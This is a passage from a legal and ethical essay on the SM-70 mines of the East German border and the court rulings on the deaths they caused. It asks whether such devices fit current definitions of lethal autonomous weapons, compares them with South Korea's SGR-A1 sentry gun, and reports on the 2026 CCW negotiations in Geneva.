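They held that none of the escape attempts counted as a serious crime under East German law, since the victims were unarmed and threatened nobody. That part of their reasoning is open to doubt, because the criminal code listed crossing the border "jointly with others" among the serious cases, and Gueffroy had tried to cross with a friend. An East German court could have called that a serious crime without distorting the text. This matters less for the mine deaths, because the duties to warn and to preserve life would have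 applied even to a serious crime.

### Whether this was retroactive punishment

The objection to the convictions is that German courts punished the defendants under an interpretation of East German law that no East German court would have adopted. Judge Egils Levits, who agreed with the verdict, conceded in a separate opinion that East German courts applying the same provisions "would never have come to the same result". He also wrote that the human rights clauses in communist constitutions were largely propaganda. On that view, the defendants could know the written law and still have no reason to expect punishment for ignoring it.

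Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had faced the problem in October 1996. It called the ban on retroactive punishment absolute, but reasoned that the ban protects people's trust in laws made by a democratic legislature that respects basic rights. East Germany had outlawed killing but excused, and even encouraged, killings at the border. The court held that people who relied on such an excuse did not deserve the same protection, because the excuse gravely violated human rights that the international community recognised. It drew on the legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch, who argued after the Nazi period that a law loses its force when its conflict with justice becomes intolerable.

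The Strasbourg judges relied more on the defendants' own role. Kessler, Streletz and Krenz had helped to create the gap between the published laws and the secret orders, so they could not claim that it had misled them. The judges held that a practice that emptied the written law of its content was not "law" in the sense of Article 7. They also noted that East Germany's own freely elected parliament had asked in 1990 for the old regime's injustices to be prosecuted.

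This reply is persuasive when applied to the people who wrote the orders, but it works only because East Germany happened to want to look like a state under the rule of law, and so never openly legalised the killings. Judge Boštjan Zupančič acknowledged in his separate opinion that if it had, "this would have been a different case". Levits also did not want the outcome to depend on the wording of a dictatorship's laws. He and Judge Loukis Loucaides would also have treated the killings as crimes against humanity, which international law already punished whatever East German law allowed.

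The covenant on civil and political rights does not cover all the deaths either, because Seifert, Franck and Vogler died before East Germany ratified it in November 1974. The BGH (1994) dealt with the period before ratification in a companion judgment on earlier shootings in Berlin, and in the leaders' case it held that the same principles applied to mines. Franck's death was less of a problem because he died in West Germany, so the BGH could apply West German homicide law directly.

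The argument that the defendants had created the unlawful practice themselves is much weaker for ordinary soldiers. The Strasbourg judges also rejected a complaint from a former border guard, known as K.-H.W., on the same day, but not unanimously.

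## How far the comparison with autonomous weapons holds

There appear to be few explicit comparisons between the SM-70 and autonomous weapons. *Autonome Waffen*, a course text from Hochschule Trier, a German university of applied sciences, makes one in a single sentence. According to the text, landmines and the automatic firing devices on the inner German border do not count as autonomous weapons, but they were machines for killing people automatically.

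The text gives no reason for leaving out devices like the SM-70. Its strict definition would exclude them, because it requires a device to find its own way to a target with sensors and software. But the text also uses a looser test, under which a weapon is autonomous if it can act by itself once someone has started it. Its examples include ship defences that shoot down incoming missiles automatically because a crew would be too slow. The SM-70 also acted without human control, so the difference is presumably that a ship's system detects a particular missile and aims at it.

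Some writers call landmines autonomous weapons. Al Qubaisi (2025), in *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI*, includes anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines because they work independently through a trigger once active. The same reasoning would cover the SM-70, but the argument is about mines in general, not the East German fence.

### What the definitions require

Under the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further operator action. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quotes this alongside a 2026 definition by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which also requires that the weapon select and engage targets without human intervention. The SM-70 fits most of this wording. Troops activated it by connecting the power, and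 it fired without an operator when someone disturbed the wire, but it is doubtful whether it "selected" targets, as both definitions require.

The directive also excludes mines, so the Pentagon would not put a new SM-70 through the directive's review of autonomous weapons. This exclusion doesn't show that mines would otherwise meet the definition, or settle what "select" means, because the directive excludes unguided munitions too, and they plainly don't select anything.

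Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) discuss autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE on LAWS). GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional text from December, describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on an international law blog, quotes the main sentence of the new definition in paragraph 25. The SM-70 clearly meets all but one of its clauses.

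| Wording of paragraph 25 | The SM-70 |
|---|---|
| Weapons and technological components "operating together" | Yes: a charge, a switch and wires |
| "capable of identifying, selecting" a target | Disputed |
| Engaging the target "in a way that results in loss of life" | Yes |
| No "intervention by a human being operating the system" | Yes: nobody approved a firing or could stop it |

Before the group adopted the paragraph, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record how the group understood it. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, what matters is what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals to make purpose or primary function decisive and had not adopted them. A government therefore could not exclude a device like the SM-70 by arguing that it was mainly a barrier or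 that many of its victims survived.

The chair also addressed the more serious objection that the builders of the fence had already chosen everyone who touched the wire as a target. Under paragraph 25, a system does not count as autonomous if people have determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". The chair's example was a particular military formation that the people planning the attack had identified. But if people choose only a category and the system determines which members to attack, it still counts as autonomous. East Germany's leaders had chosen a category, without knowing who would come to the fence or when.

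This leaves the words "identify" and "select", which are much harder to apply to a wire.

### A refugee, a deer and a guard

If a refugee, a deer and a border guard inspecting the fence each pushed the same wire equally hard on different nights, with the power on, the switch would close the circuit and the charge would explode each time. The SM-70 measured only the tension of the wire, so it would react the same way and send the same signal to the command tower in all three cases.

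Sari points out that in ordinary English, selecting something means choosing it over alternatives by some criterion. It is hard to see how the SM-70 did this, since it never had two possible targets to compare and could not pass over one person and attack the next.

Someone who wanted to include the SM-70 among autonomous weapons could reply that a threshold is also a criterion. The switch did not respond to small changes in the wire's tension, just as image-recognition software may reject an object whose score is too low. People set the threshold in both cases. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* lists what people typically decide before launching an autonomous weapon: the criteria for a category of targets, the profile the system will look for, and how confident a match must be. The SM-70's engineers made crude versions of these decisions when they designed the switch.

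This reply is stronger than it looks, but it overlooks what the two numbers measure. A recognition score should indicate how closely an object resembles, for example, a tank, while the tension of a wire indicates how hard something is pulling on it. The border troops wanted to stop people from escaping, and used tension on a wire as a sign that someone was trying to. The deer would count as a correct hit only if the target were anything that disturbed the wire. The troops didn't see it that way, since they put up a second wire to stop birds from setting off the mines.

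A pull on the wire was a useful sign of an escape attempt only because of where the wire was. East Germany had cleared the land near the border and kept most people out of it, so a person who reached the last fence was probably trying to leave. The planners did most of the target selection when they chose the site, and the device determined when to fire.

Sari argues that people help identify and select targets even when a weapon is autonomous, so a definition should depend on how the operator and the system divide that work. By that standard the SM-70's share was tiny. It detected a disturbance and fired, so "automatic" describes it better than "autonomous". Hochschule Trier's classification is therefore right, although a lawyer could defend the opposite reading of paragraph 25, whose main sentence sets no minimum complexity. The December text also allowed for certain types of systems to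 be excluded later. Mines would be an obvious candidate, because the CCW already has a protocol on them.

### The case for the analogy

An automatic weapon can still raise the same moral and legal problems as an autonomous one. The most important similarity is that nobody decides to kill the particular person who dies. A guard who saw Wolfgang Vogler on the fence in 1974 could have shouted, waited or aimed wide. Instead, three SM-70s exploded because of decisions other people had made before anyone knew Vogler would be there.

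Such decisions can also go out of date. Frank Mater died in March 1984 because of a device that the government had publicly promised to remove more than five months earlier. States raised a related worry about modern weapons at the expert group's last session, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Ireland objected to leaving out systems whose targets a human has specified in advance. Its delegate argued that the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the more ground it covers. A live SM-70 could hang on the fence for years after any such assessment.

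The trigger also reacted in the same way to an unarmed teenager and an armed soldier, and raising one's hands or calling for help made no difference. Better sensors might tell the two apart, but they would have more trouble recognising that someone was surrendering or lost.

The December text states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", and German courts had already applied much the same idea when they convicted East Germany's leaders over the SM-70 deaths. But their case was easier than many that autonomous weapons might produce, because the leaders knew that the devices could kill refugees and approved them anyway. If a drone attacked a bus because its software mistook it for a military truck, prosecutors might find nobody who had wanted or expected that result. The convictions also concerned political and military leaders, so they are a weak guide to the liability of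 engineers.

The SM-70 is perhaps most useful as a test of the proposed safeguards. The December text recommends that states keep autonomous weapons under a responsible chain of command, limit where and how often they can attack, make sure their effects are predictable, and be able to deactivate them. It also recommends preventing a system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention. East Germany's use of the SM-70 largely met these recommendations. Each device hung in a known place, could fire only once, and could not change its own behaviour. Officers could cut the power, and orders came through a military hierarchy.

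The SM-70 still killed people who threatened nobody, because its owners wanted to use it that way. The relevant safeguard is a limit on what a weapon may attack. The December text recommends such a limit, restricting autonomous weapons to military objects. In August the ICRC (2026) went further and proposed banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. If the SM-70 counted as autonomous, that rule would prohibit it regardless of how well it worked.

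### Where the analogy fails

The SM-70 could not search for targets, so people who stayed away from the fence were safe from it. Israel's Harpy and Harop drones, by contrast, can circle over an area for hours in search of radar stations, according to Hochschule Trier. A weapon that moves like this can end up in places and situations that its operators may not have expected.

The SM-70's behaviour was also easy to predict. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains why older weapons that shoot down projectiles are easier to control than newer autonomous systems. The older weapons have users close by and targets with a simple, fixed profile, so an operator can probably understand what might make them fire. PAX is more worried about artificial intelligence, complex target recognition, mobile weapons and groups of systems that work together. East German border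 officers faced none of those difficulties. Even the SM-70's accidents were of familiar kinds, because it fired in a fixed direction when something disturbed its wire and did not classify what it detected or learn from it.

This makes the SM-70 a poor precedent for one of the main fears about autonomous weapons, that they will do something their users neither want nor foresee. A deer could set off one or a few devices, whereas faulty recognition software could cause the same mistake on the same day in every weapon that carries it.

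The SM-70 was dangerous to civilians despite its simplicity. A simple target profile is reassuring in a missile defence because civilians don't fly towards warships at the speed of a missile, but nearly everyone who fitted the SM-70's profile at the fence was a civilian.

Much of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns whether they can distinguish civilians from combatants in war. East Germany used the SM-70 in peacetime against its own citizens. The main wrong was the decision to kill people for leaving, and the device's inability to discriminate added to it. A version that could reliably identify people might have spared the deer, and perhaps the guards, while killing the same refugees.

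Finally, outsiders could see the SM-70. West Germans watched troops install the devices, the British Army counted them, and Michael Gartenschläger's thefts allowed experts to take one apart. An inspector who counted drones would learn much less, because the ability to select targets may depend on software that the inspector can't see and that the owner can change overnight. EJIL: Talk! points out that when sensors, computers and weapons are networked, the parts that work together may also vary from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to determine in advance which of them make up the autonomous weapon.

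### South Korea's sentry gun

South Korea's SGR-A1, which Samsung developed, more closely resembles the weapons in the current debate than the SM-70 does. Hochschule Trier describes it as a robot with a machine gun that South Korea uses to secure its border with North Korea. It distinguishes friend from foe with optical and acoustic sensors. Like the SM-70, it guards a fixed line through a divided country, but it can turn towards a particular person, and its sensors give it some basis for treating a person and a deer differently.

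Accounts conflict on how much control people keep over the gun. The manufacturer has said that an operator must give the order to fire, while other descriptions mention a mode in which the gun can fire by itself. It is also unclear how many of the guns, if any, are in service today. A Hochschule Trier text that covers events up to late 2024 describes the gun's use in the present tense, and adds that people still control many of the weapons it discusses, often remotely.

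If an operator does have to approve each shot, the SGR-A1 leaves more of the killing to human judgement than the SM-70 did, despite being far more sophisticated. The operator could also accept a person's surrender. But it still matters whether the SGR-A1 has an automatic mode, because on the chair's reading of paragraph 25, a gun that can select and shoot people without an operator would count as autonomous even if the army never used it that way.

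### The talks in Geneva

The expert group met formally for 30 days over three years to produce its report. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records that the group's chair presented the report in September 2026 to the committee preparing the CCW's review conference. The group recommended that the conference endorse its text, without deciding whether it should become law, and agree on how to continue the work.

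Governments at that meeting already disagreed about what to do next. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and argued that more discussion would not resolve the questions the group had left open. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. Turkey had told the expert group a few days earlier that the group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument.

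The conference opened on 16 November and ran past its final evening into the morning of 21 November. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) gives the number of states parties as 128. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the number of supporters halfway through the week as 98. But the CCW works by consensus, so a large majority was not enough.

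In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) traces how the draft's wording changed on the last night of the conference. Løvold favours binding rules and blames both countries, but the changes are informative whether or not one agrees about the blame. The conference had begun with a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. In the draft at about two in the morning, states would still negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three both were gone, and the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

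The drafting of rules on autonomous weapons will continue until 2028, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The conference left the expert group to recommend whether the rules should be legally binding. Russia, or any other state that disagrees with the recommendation, can still withhold its consent.

Even a binding CCW protocol would probably not cover a border fence like East Germany's. States extended the convention to civil wars in 2001, but not to peacetime. Members of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, by contrast, promise never to use anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances", and the treaty's definition of a mine would fit the SM-70. Governments that wanted that ban negotiated it outside the CCW after failing to get it there. Løvold thinks supporters of rules on autonomous weapons will now have to do the same. A separate treaty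 would also let them decide whether those rules apply to a government's treatment of its own people in peacetime.
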